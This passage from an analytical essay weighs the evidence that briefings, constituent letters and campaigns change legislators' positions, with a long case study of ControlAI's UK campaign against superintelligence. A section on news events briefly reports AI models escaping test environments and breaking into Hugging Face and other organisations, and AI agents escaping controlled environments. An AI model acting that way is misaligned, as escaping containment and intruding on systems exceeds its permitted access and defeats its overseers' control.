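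Many lobbyists may be trying to help legislators who already agree with them, rather than to change minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists give these allies information, political intelligence and free labour so that they can get more done. An experiment that measures only whether legislators change their positions would miss this help. Camp and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested lobbying late in the process, when the bills' contents were largely settled. Someone who knows a lot about AI may therefore achieve more by helping a sympathetic legislator draft a bill than by briefing ten sceptics.

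### Staff and fellow legislators

The best evidence that facts can change a legislator's position comes from the same southern legislature a year earlier. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes working there as an intern for the Veterans Caucus and briefing 76 legislators, each on four bills chosen at random from 16. He met nearly all of them in person and gave them short reports on the problem, the current law and the cost. He told them the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

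Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others. After adjustment for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4. The briefings had the most effect on legislators who often supported the sponsor's other bills, and little effect on those who rarely did.

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer's briefings pointed out. Legislators who heard about it were 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This suggests they were responding to the content, not just the attention. However, Zelizer singled out this bill afterwards, and neither difference is significant under the usual two-sided test. The sponsor had also corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have been acting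 on outdated information.

Zelizer also studied whether a briefing affects legislators who did not receive it. Most members of this legislature share office suites, usually with friends. He combined the first year's data with data from the following year, when he and his colleagues also tested the citizen advocate. Camp and colleagues report the same second-year staffer results, so the two studies are not independent.

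| Who was due a briefing on the bill | Share of bills cosponsored | Adjusted effect, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither officemate | 10.4% | – | – |
| Only the other officemate | 19.1% | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Only the legislator | 20.8% | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Both | 19.7% | 11.8 | 2.9 |

A briefing had nearly 80% as much effect on the officemate as on the legislator who received it. Similarity between officemates cannot explain this, because the bills each legislator was briefed on were chosen at random. But the officemate may have learned the facts second-hand or simply copied the legislator's position, and the data cannot show which.

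Zelizer concludes from the last row that briefings and cues from colleagues strengthen each other. This depends entirely on the adjustment, since the raw share is no higher when both officemates were due a briefing than when only one was. It also rests on only 88 legislator-bill pairs.

Cues had an effect of 8.6 points on bills that reached the floor and 0.3 points on bills that failed in committee. This fits the idea that legislators ask a colleague for advice only when they have to vote. Two earlier studies, one based on the lottery for offices in Congress, found no important cue-taking between office neighbours or between legislators with similar ideologies. Legislators may listen to friends more than to office neighbours.

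In a third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators randomly chose which bills to discuss at its meetings. Discussing a bill increased cosponsorship and votes for it, especially among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's. These legislators normally supported the other party's bills less than their ideology would predict, and discussion nearly eliminated that gap. If the same holds for AI, a sponsor could gain more support by discussing her bill with a mixed group of colleagues than by spending the same time with her own party.

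### Constituents

The political scientist Daniel Bergan writes in *Contacting your legislator?* that emails from voters urging New Hampshire legislators to support smoke-free workplaces raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points. The average legislator in the treated group received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence for people considering such campaigns.

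*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested a phone campaign for a Michigan bill requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy. Callers working for a health charity phoned people in the districts of randomly chosen legislators. The callers described the case of Matt Epling, a pupil who killed himself after older students assaulted him, and offered to connect people to their legislator's office for free. Those who agreed were asked to give their name and urge the legislator to vote for the bill.

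The researchers planned 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator in the treated groups over two weeks, and none to the rest. Being on the list for calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Planning 65 calls worked no better than planning 22, but the experiment was too small to rule out a difference.

In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015), Bergan reports that the effect of these contacts did not depend on a legislator's party or gender or on how competitive the district was. The experiment provides only weak evidence of this. He and Cole checked ten characteristics and only party seemed to matter, but one such result out of ten could easily be chance.

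Votes are a more important outcome than tweets, and the Michigan bill faced some opposition, from a conservative Christian group and from some Republicans who saw it as a way to promote gay rights. But each experiment tested a simple request on a single issue, and neither compared constituents with anyone else.

A later experiment by Yan compared calls from an interest group's staff with calls from constituents. As Camp and colleagues summarise it, the staff's calls made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls persuaded them. Jeff Smith's *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion. Smith, a former Missouri state senator, found that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes. However, he did not assign the contacts at random,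 and people may contact legislators mostly about bills that already have a chance of passing.

### Learning about the policy and learning about voters

A legislator who changes her position after a call or a meeting may have learned something about the policy, such as its cost or a drafting mistake, or about voters, such as how many of them care. She can learn facts about a policy from anyone she trusts, and unfavorable ones should lower her support. Information about voters should matter mainly when it concerns her own district, and it can change her vote even if she learns nothing about the bill's merits.

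For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. According to the abstract, as quoted by Washington Monthly, these legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents.

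The table compares what legislators could have learned in five of the experiments.

| Contact | About the policy | About voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucus briefing (Zelizer) | What the bill does and costs | Nothing | Cosponsorship up 5 points, but support fell for the flawed bill |
| District poll (Butler and Nickerson) | Nothing | What the district wants | Votes closer to the district's opinion |
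| Constituents' calls (Bergan and Cole) | Very little | That some voters care | Votes for the bill up 12 points |
| Advocate's briefing (Camp and colleagues) | The same as from the staffer | Little | No detectable effect |
| Restaurant instead of office (Grose and colleagues) | The same in both places | Nothing | Public support up only after the restaurant |

The caucus briefings and the district polls best separate the two explanations, and both had an effect. The Michigan calls are harder to classify because they also reminded a legislator's office that the bill existed. Yan's experiment suggests that it matters who is calling, which supports the explanation that lawmakers are moved by learning about voters. The restaurant meals don't fit either explanation.

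The evidence that legislators follow voters' opinions in order to be re-elected is surprisingly weak. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. The results generally fit theories in which voters elect people who share their views, and gave little support to theories based on re-election. If voters do choose legislators this way, many legislators already agree with their districts, and a poll or a letter can change the votes only of those who have misjudged their district or have no firm view of their own.

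The two routes suit different speakers. A constituent who writes to her representative about AI provides information about voters, even if she cannot explain how a language model works. A researcher from another state can provide only information about the policy, so she needs to be accurate and to earn the legislator's trust. Admitting a bill's weaknesses might help her earn that trust, though none of these experiments tested this.

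Researchers could test whether briefings and voter opinion change legislators' positions on AI by randomly sending each legislator a briefing on a particular bill, a poll of their district, both or neither. A rise in support for the bill after the poll alone would show that legislators respond to voters.

### Who gets a meeting

All this depends on the message reaching the legislator or someone she listens to. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman tested how much being a donor helps someone get a meeting. In summer 2013, a liberal campaign group called CREDO Action asked for meetings with 191 members of the US House of Representatives about a bill to ban a chemical. All belonged to the same party, and none had cosponsored the bill.

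The group had recruited about a dozen of its members in each district who had given money to political campaigns. In a random third of the emails, it called them "active political donors", and in the rest, "concerned constituents". The emails were otherwise the same, and they did not claim that anyone had given money to the legislator.

| Most senior person who met the group | Constituents | Donors |
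|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other district staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| Nobody | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors were about five times as likely as constituents to get a meeting with the member or the chief of staff (8 of 64 offices, or 12.5%, compared with 3 of 127, or 2.4%). With so few meetings, the exact ratio is very uncertain, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. Kalla and Broockman describe the donors as mainly small, grassroots donors in *Evidence that Legislators Grant Special Access to Donors*, a short summary of the experiment.

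Better access did not visibly increase cosponsorship of the bill. Nine members cosponsored it during the study, an equal share of each group, and several of them had never answered the request for a meeting. Nine cosponsors are too few to show whether the meetings had an effect.

An ordinary constituent who emails a congressional office about AI should therefore expect to meet junior staff, if anyone. But CREDO sent each office only two emails, and Kalla and Broockman think that calling or visiting would have secured more meetings. Junior staff can also be worth persuading, because legislative assistants work on policy and can pass on what they learn, although other district staff rarely have policy duties.

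### How far the results carry over to AI

Most of these bills were obscure or fairly uncontroversial. The legislature Zelizer studied had 579 registered lobbyists for 737 groups, none of which represented veterans. He doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on something as prominent as Obamacare. In *Informational Lobbying*, a review of research on Congress, Lerner (2020) was 65% confident that lobbying works better on issues the public isn't paying attention to. He was also 70% confident that a dollar spent opposing a proposal does more than a dollar spent supporting it. If he is right about this, people who want binding rules on the most powerful AI systems have a harder task than the companies that oppose them.

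Much AI legislation is less prominent than that. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, and 145 became law (Weinberg 2026, *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*). Most voters cannot have heard of more than a handful of these bills. The experiments are probably a better guide to a little-known state bill, such as one on reporting accidents involving AI, than to a national law that the largest companies are fighting.

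State legislators also have less help than members of Congress. The legislature in Zelizer's experiments had few staff and met for only about four months a year, so a free briefing was useful. An office with its own policy advisers may already have the facts. Three emails about smoking are also easier to notice in a small state office than among the thousands of messages sent to a US senator.

The largest reported effects are probably overestimates as well. Experiments with a few dozen legislators in each group can detect only large effects, so those that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Camp and colleagues add that lobbying, party leaders, the press and voters cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same legislator. Legislators must therefore ignore most appeals. A campaign is unlikely to raise support by 20 points with three emails.

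Public support is also an imperfect measure of private belief. A legislator may add her name to a bill because a colleague asked, or she may privately favour rules on AI but keep quiet because her party's leaders don't favour them. Zelizer quotes the former senator Richard Lugar, who argued that cosponsorships are carefully considered declarations, whereas votes depend more on circumstances. Even so, a declaration shows where a legislator wants people to think she stands. A confidential survey before and after a briefing would show more about her beliefs, but Camp and colleagues, Zelizer, and Bergan and Cole used only public records in their experiments.

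Whether a legislator's support is sincere may not matter much to someone who wants a law, because an insincere vote counts just as much. But a legislator who signed on only to please a constituent may not defend the bill when opponents propose amendments.

### When letters cost nothing to write

Legislators can learn what voters care about from letters partly because writing one takes effort. If forty people in a district each spent an evening writing about AI, many others there probably care too. Software can now produce forty different letters in a minute, and a legislator may not be able to distinguish them from letters people wrote themselves.

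Suppose she thinks it equally likely that many of her voters care about AI rules and that few do. If many care, there is a 60% chance of forty letters this month, and if few care, the chance is only 5%. Once forty letters arrive, she should put the probability that many care at

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%.

Now suppose that any campaign can generate letters cheaply. The chance of forty letters rises to 80% if many people care, but to 50% if few do. The same forty letters now give

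0.80 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 62%.

The letters have become much weaker evidence, including those from people who sat down and wrote their own.

Weinberg reports that Southern California's main air pollution authority received at least 20,000 AI-generated comments on a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. The authority dropped the plan, and he says the comments appear to have contributed. This suggests that AI-generated messages can sway officials, at least until officials learn to discount them. Neither the number of comments nor the authority's decision shows what residents wanted.

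In response, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill to exclude AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in the state's public records and open meetings laws. Weinberg supports the principle but points out that agencies would still need a way to tell which comments come from people.

Letters from real people do not give an accurate picture of a district either. The economist Lucy Page cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans said they had contacted a politician or official in the past year, and argues that who takes part could affect what governments do. Campaigns also prompt many of the messages. In Michigan the callers were real constituents, but most would probably not have called that week if the charity had not offered to connect them.

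As letters become less informative, legislators have reason to give more weight to contact that is harder to fake, such as a visit from someone who can show that she lives in the district. In Michigan, 22 planned calls seemed to work as well as 65, which offers some hope to small groups. But if offices rely more on meetings, donors' easier access to them will matter more.

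## Campaigns to persuade lawmakers about AI risk

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes a field experiment on AI, so it is more direct evidence of how lawmakers respond to AI than experiments on bills about veterans or smoking. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, and randomly assigned each office one of six messages.

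Half of the messages framed AI as an issue of economic and technological competition, and half as an ethical issue. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. A comparison group received only a description of the think tank and a link to its website. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar, and the researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

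Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff were surprised that stories did as well as expert information on such a technical subject, and that ethical messages did as well as economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to engage.

These are relative increases, so the absolute increases could be small. If 5% of the comparison offices engaged, a 34% increase would raise that to 6.7%, or 17 more offices per thousand. If 1% engaged, the increase would be three or four offices per thousand. The links also differed, and a busy aide may prefer a fact sheet to an organisation's home page whatever the email says, which would account for some of the increase.

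A legislator can also engage with material without agreeing with it. For example, she might open a fact sheet about facial recognition and decide that the police should use more of it. The experiment is evidence about how to get legislators' attention, which a campaign needs before it can persuade them.

Stories do not always help. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes trials of emails to legislators about substance use. More recipients clicked on the fact sheet when senders told their own story, but fewer did when the story was about someone else. The story of Robert Williams seems to have worked even though it was about someone other than the sender, perhaps because few legislators had heard anything like it in 2021.

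### What state legislators thought about AI

The researchers then invited the same legislators to take a survey. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report the answers that 129 state legislators gave in late 2021 and early 2022. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. The parties agreed about the risks but disagreed about how firmly the government should respond.

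| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer less formal government oversight | 33% | 53% |
| Prefer the industry to regulate itself | 0% | 8% |

Only about 2% of the legislators responded, so the sample may overrepresent people interested in AI. It included about 43 Democrats, so each one shifts their percentages by more than two points. The survey also predates ChatGPT. Still, the partisan gap on formal regulation is large, and it matters for anyone who wants binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, because a Republican legislator may fully agree that AI is risky and still prefer a softer remedy.

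Jacobson and colleagues also traced how four AI laws passed. In Idaho, a 2019 bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial would have required companies to show that the software was unbiased. After opponents denied that there was any bias, the sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule that the public could inspect the software's workings, and the bill passed unanimously. Illinois legislators from both parties supported telling job applicants when AI would assess their interviews, but some Republicans opposed a later proposal to make companies report applicants' race. In Colorado, a bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote in 2021, after insurers and civil rights groups took opposite sides. A bill on facial recognition won more Republican votes a year later, after six academics supported it.

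Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily when a problem seems new than when it resembles an old dispute between the parties. Loss of control over AI is new in this sense, which should help campaigners persuade members of both parties. But the campaigners propose formal regulation, and the parties disagreed strongly about that.

Cooperation between the parties on AI may be ending. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that Democratic state lawmakers share bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying in a private group chat. Political funds that favour lighter regulation are spending record amounts against state candidates who want tougher rules. A Republican lawmaker who might have agreed with a constituent about AI in 2021 may now see tougher rules as a Democratic cause.

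### ControlAI's statement

In Britain, the non-profit ControlAI runs the largest campaign of personal persuasion about AI risk that has published its figures. The organisation wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most kinds of thinking and could escape their control. It began with no contacts in Parliament. Its advisers wrote to parliamentarians, offered a briefing, and asked those who came to sign a statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak publicly and to propose legislation.

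The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It adds that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. These figures come from an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, who relied on ControlAI's reports and information from its staff. The campaign had held more than 160 meetings, with about three employees working on Parliament. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

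A signature is limited evidence of what a lawmaker believes about AI risk. The sentence about extinction is a true report of what other people have said, so a parliamentarian can sign it without her own estimate of the risk. Many Labour members could also easily accept the request for binding regulation, because the Labour government had promised AI legislation. However, signatories do endorse the view that superintelligence would endanger security, which a sceptic could not honestly do.

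### What the adviser says worked

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that 80–85% of those she met knew little about AI beyond occasionally using a chatbot. Writing to them without an introduction worked better than she had expected. She kept writing when they did not reply, and some thanked her for it. Many found a 45-minute briefing useful because they had so few staff to research the subject for them.

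Her briefings relied heavily on other people's authority. If she said that AI could cause extinction, the listener would ask how, and she felt she lacked the standing to answer convincingly. So she began with the 2023 statement by scientists and company heads and let the parliamentarian read the list of names. She then explained how AI developers train systems they do not fully understand. The list encourages listeners to take their cue from the signatories, but the explanation gives attentive listeners arguments to judge for themselves. The statement that parliamentarians sign begins with the same names, so one cannot tell from their signatures whether the names or the arguments persuaded them.

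Some objections came up repeatedly. Parliamentarians suspected that company heads were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investment, and García Martínez replied that scientists who were not seeking investment had given the same warning. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous. A staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Others doubted that a government unable to remove harmful videos from the internet could control superintelligence.

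*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which García Martínez wrote after doubling the number of briefings, adds advice on what to ask for. One parliamentarian had interrupted her to say that he could go home "very aware and still not know what to do". She now mentions specific next steps earlier. She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but found that party mattered less than personal background, such as having studied computer science or having a child who worked in technology. She advises against changing the message for different parties, partly because the parties will find out.

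This advice is plausible, and much of it would suit a conversation with a colleague. But she learned it by watching which meetings went well, without a comparison group. She says parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that they found a meeting pointless, so she judges success by what they do afterwards.

Parliamentary staffers and MPs who saw the draft statement warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but they were wrong. ControlAI did not test a milder statement, which might have attracted more signatures or been too bland to notice. People who read the test messages had ranked extinction last among the harms that would move them to act. The campaign's success does not contradict that result, because a parliamentarian in a 45-minute meeting hears much more than a single message.

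### How many would have signed anyway

The 48.5% is the share of people who signed after a meeting. It would equal the effect of the meetings only if none of them would have signed without one, and some probably would have:

effect of a meeting = 48.5% − share who would have signed without it.

If 5% of the people who came to meetings would have signed the statement after only an email from ControlAI, the meetings raised the signing rate by 43.5 percentage points, and 160 meetings produced about 70 extra signatures. If 30% would have signed after only an email, the meetings raised the rate by 18.5 points and produced about 30 extra signatures. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

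ControlAI's figures show that some parliamentarians sign without a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings were with people who had not yet signed, 48.5% of them would yield only about 78 signatures. At least about 47 of the 125 signatories, more than a third, must therefore have signed in some other way, such as by email or before the meeting started.

Those 47 are about 3% of the roughly 1,500 parliamentarians in the four legislatures who had not had a briefing. The 45-point gap between that rate and the 48.5% among those who were briefed probably overstates the effect of the meetings. A parliamentarian who spends 45 minutes hearing about the dangers of AI is probably more worried or more curious than one who ignores the email, so those who came would have signed at a higher rate than the rest even if ControlAI had not met them.

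ControlAI's conversion rate excludes people who had already signed, which removes the most obvious cases of selection. It still counts anyone who was ready to sign and waiting to be asked.

Even the lower estimate of 18.5 points is larger than most effects in the experiments on state legislators. Zelizer's briefings, for example, raised cosponsorship by 5 points. The estimate could still be right, because few parliamentarians had a settled view of superintelligence and signing a statement is easier than cosponsoring a bill that business groups oppose. But the true effect could be below 18.5 points if more than 30% would have signed anyway.

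ControlAI could have measured the effect with little extra effort by approaching parliamentarians in random order. Those not yet approached would have served as a control group. With several hundred parliamentarians in each group, an overall difference of 6 percentage points in the share who signed would have been easy to detect.

Emails from constituents seem to have produced few signatures on their own. The campaign's UK subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza and the co-author attribute 5 to 10 signatories directly to them, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. This estimate leaves out any parliamentarian who agreed to a meeting because constituents had written to her. In New Hampshire, about three emails per legislator apparently had a large effect, but those legislators already had to vote on smoke-free workplaces and only needed to choose a side.

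### Whether support began to spread by itself

García Martínez describes three stages. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win because they had the fewest fellow supporters. Support then grew steadily until it reached 40 to 50 people. After that, supporters introduced her to colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and "interest spread from parliamentarian to parliamentarian". This pattern would fit Granovetter's threshold model. She wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster.

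The published counts support part of this account.

| Date | Reported supporters | Average gain per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0 | – |
| Mid-May 2025 | about 23 | 4 |
| December 2025 | just over 100 | 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 |

The May 2025 figure is an estimate based on García Martínez's report that one in three of just over 70 parliamentarians had signed. The number of signatures grew faster in the second half of 2025. Each signature must have become easier to obtain, because she was not holding briefings more often. Her first 70 took about six or eight months and the next 70 took about nine.

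But growth then slowed to less than half its peak rate, even as she described it as accelerating. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, has since written in PoliticsHome that the coalition includes "over 125 parliamentarians", which doesn't suggest a new surge. The campaign may have run out of people who were easy to persuade. It may also have stopped seeking signatures when it began asking for a ban.

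Signing rates also rose, from about 33% of the people briefed by May 2025 to 48.5% a year later. If 23 of the first 70 people signed and 78 of the first 160 did, then 55 of the last 90 signed, or 61%. The briefings may have improved, or seeing colleagues' names on the list may have reassured people. But supporters also tend to introduce friends who think as they do, so the later meetings may have included more people who already agreed.

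### Deepfakes, rogue agents and the news

Other things were also making parliamentarians worry about AI during the campaign, including two that García Martínez mentions herself. Sexualised deepfakes, which AI tools can now produce in large numbers, led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate. AI systems were also improving quickly enough for people to notice in their daily lives.

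In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. These incidents cannot explain the 125 signatures, which ControlAI had collected by early May, but they may explain much of the attention that a ban on superintelligence received in September. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes an open letter in which the Labour MP Darren Jones urged the United Nations to intervene.

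Press coverage is harder to classify, because some of it came from the campaign. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, counts 18 media publications that resulted from its work up to January 2026. If an MP signed after reading one of them, the campaign persuaded her through the press rather than through personal contact.

Briefings may also make lawmakers take later events more seriously. A parliamentarian who had heard in 2025 that AI systems might evade their developers' controls would probably have taken the July incidents more seriously than a colleague new to the problem. If so, some of a briefing's effect would appear months later, when an event confirmed what the lawmaker had heard.

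### The comparison with other campaigns

One way to judge ControlAI's 125 signatures is to compare them with other campaigns' totals. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. They recommend giving it more money. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found and which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on their draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

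The conclusion depends on which legislators one counts, because ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while some other campaigns recruited only MPs. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories are MPs.

| Campaign | Months | All parliamentarians per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, AI statement | 16 | 7.8 | about 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, climate and nature bill | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
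| People's Pledge, EU referendum | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign, the Big Ask, recruited MPs faster than all three, but they signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. Zero Hour had a smaller team than ControlAI, with only one or two people working on Parliament.

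ControlAI had the disadvantage of campaigning on a subject that was almost unknown. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge had sympathetic newspapers and a wealthy chairman. But an unknown subject can also help a campaign, because no party had a position on superintelligence for MPs to defy. In contrast, 81 Conservatives had to rebel against their leaders to vote for an EU referendum.

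The overall rate of 7.8 a month also depends on counting 16 months from December 2024. García Martínez says she began briefing parliamentarians that September, which would make the period about 20 months and reduce the rate to 6.3. The eight campaigns are all well known and fairly successful, so they are a demanding standard. They cannot be used to estimate how often campaigns of this kind fail, because organisations that collect only a few signatures have little reason to publish the count.

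### From a statement to a bill

Some supporters who signed have also acted in Parliament. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and to champion an international prohibition, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. In March, with ControlAI's help, Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

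On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading human authorities. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make developing such systems a crime punishable by large fines or imprisonment. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict the resources needed to build them, and to seek a worldwide ban.

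Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. That is fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, despite the July incidents in between. Some of the 70 may be new supporters, in which case a larger share of the original signatories did not sign the letter than the totals suggest. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with a ban or not had time to reply.

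The government rejected the bill. It has also rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq. The Commons is due to debate the ban on 13 November 2026, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, because they get little parliamentary time.

Ministers' public position changed little as the campaign grew. In November 2025, a minister told the Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Another minister repeated the sentence in the Commons three weeks later (Parallel Parliament). In the January debate, the government pointed to its spending of up to £15 million on research into controlling advanced AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

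One small change came in September. On the day Sobel presented the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The campaign may deserve some credit, but ministers might have looked for such measures anyway after AI agents broke into companies over the summer.

Sobel's case for the bill also makes it harder to attribute MPs' support to the argument about extinction. He spoke in the Commons about a rogue power inside Britain's data centres and about the country's sovereignty. An MP could support the bill for those reasons and still think human extinction is far-fetched.

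### The industry's access

AI companies were meeting ministers while ControlAI was briefing backbenchers. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI between October 2024 and December 2025. Of these, 314 were at the department responsible for AI, where industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI lab DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments.

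Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. Having nothing to sell may therefore make an outside group more credible, although the veterans' advocate in Camp and colleagues' experiment had no detectable effect.

The number of ministerial meetings does not show that companies got what they wanted, since ministers also have to talk to them about investment, data centres and public contracts. MPs do not have to disclose their meetings, so nobody can compare how often companies and campaigners brief backbenchers. But the British government largely controls which bills get enough time to pass, so meetings with ministers are more useful than the same number of meetings with backbenchers. ControlAI persuaded many people who can call for a law, but few of them have the power to get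 one passed.

In the United States, companies and investors can also spend money on elections. García Martínez cites plans to put up to $200 million into two political funds before the 2026 midterms to unseat politicians whom investors consider insufficiently supportive of AI. She also cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though most of them probably spent much of their time on other matters, such as competition law and taxes. A congressman convinced by a briefing on AI risk would still have to consider whether supporting strict rules could draw a well-funded opponent in his next election.

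### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has also used this approach in Canada, where a single employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. The witnesses included people from ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, all of which campaign on AI risk. The hearings are evidence that lawmakers were willing to listen, but not that they accepted the witnesses' views.

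In the United States, campaigners working the equivalent of 1.2 full-time jobs met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. Campaigners there mostly meet staff, as CREDO's members did. These offices can lack basic knowledge. García Martínez quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who met a representative unaware that people cannot readily interpret how large language models work. In another office, the director asked for material to help explain what a data centre is. A legislator who knows this little may learn a lot from one meeting with whichever side arrives first.

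ControlAI has not published a signing rate for either country to compare with the British 48.5%. Andrea reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used ControlAI's tools to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages, or about five messages per person.

In late September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a U.S. bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set up reviews, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders credited scientists with developing the legislation, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Expert advice evidently shaped the bill, but this does not show that experts changed his mind. He may have consulted them because he was already worried. President Trump has resisted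 calls for more government oversight of AI, and his party controls Congress.

Earlier that month, ten House members from both parties gave a different reason for acting when they asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. They cited the incidents in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Some of the ten may have had a briefing months earlier that helped them see why the incidents mattered. To find out, researchers would need to know which offices campaigners had met before July and how those members had spoken about AI until then.

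## Whether changed views lead to action and law

The fifth premise is that persuasion changes what people with power do. For that to happen, people who have changed their minds usually have to act, or at least let the issue affect their vote. The government then has to respond to them, and lawmakers who have expressed support have to get a law passed. Any of these steps can fail even if every earlier conversation persuaded someone.

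### From agreeing to acting

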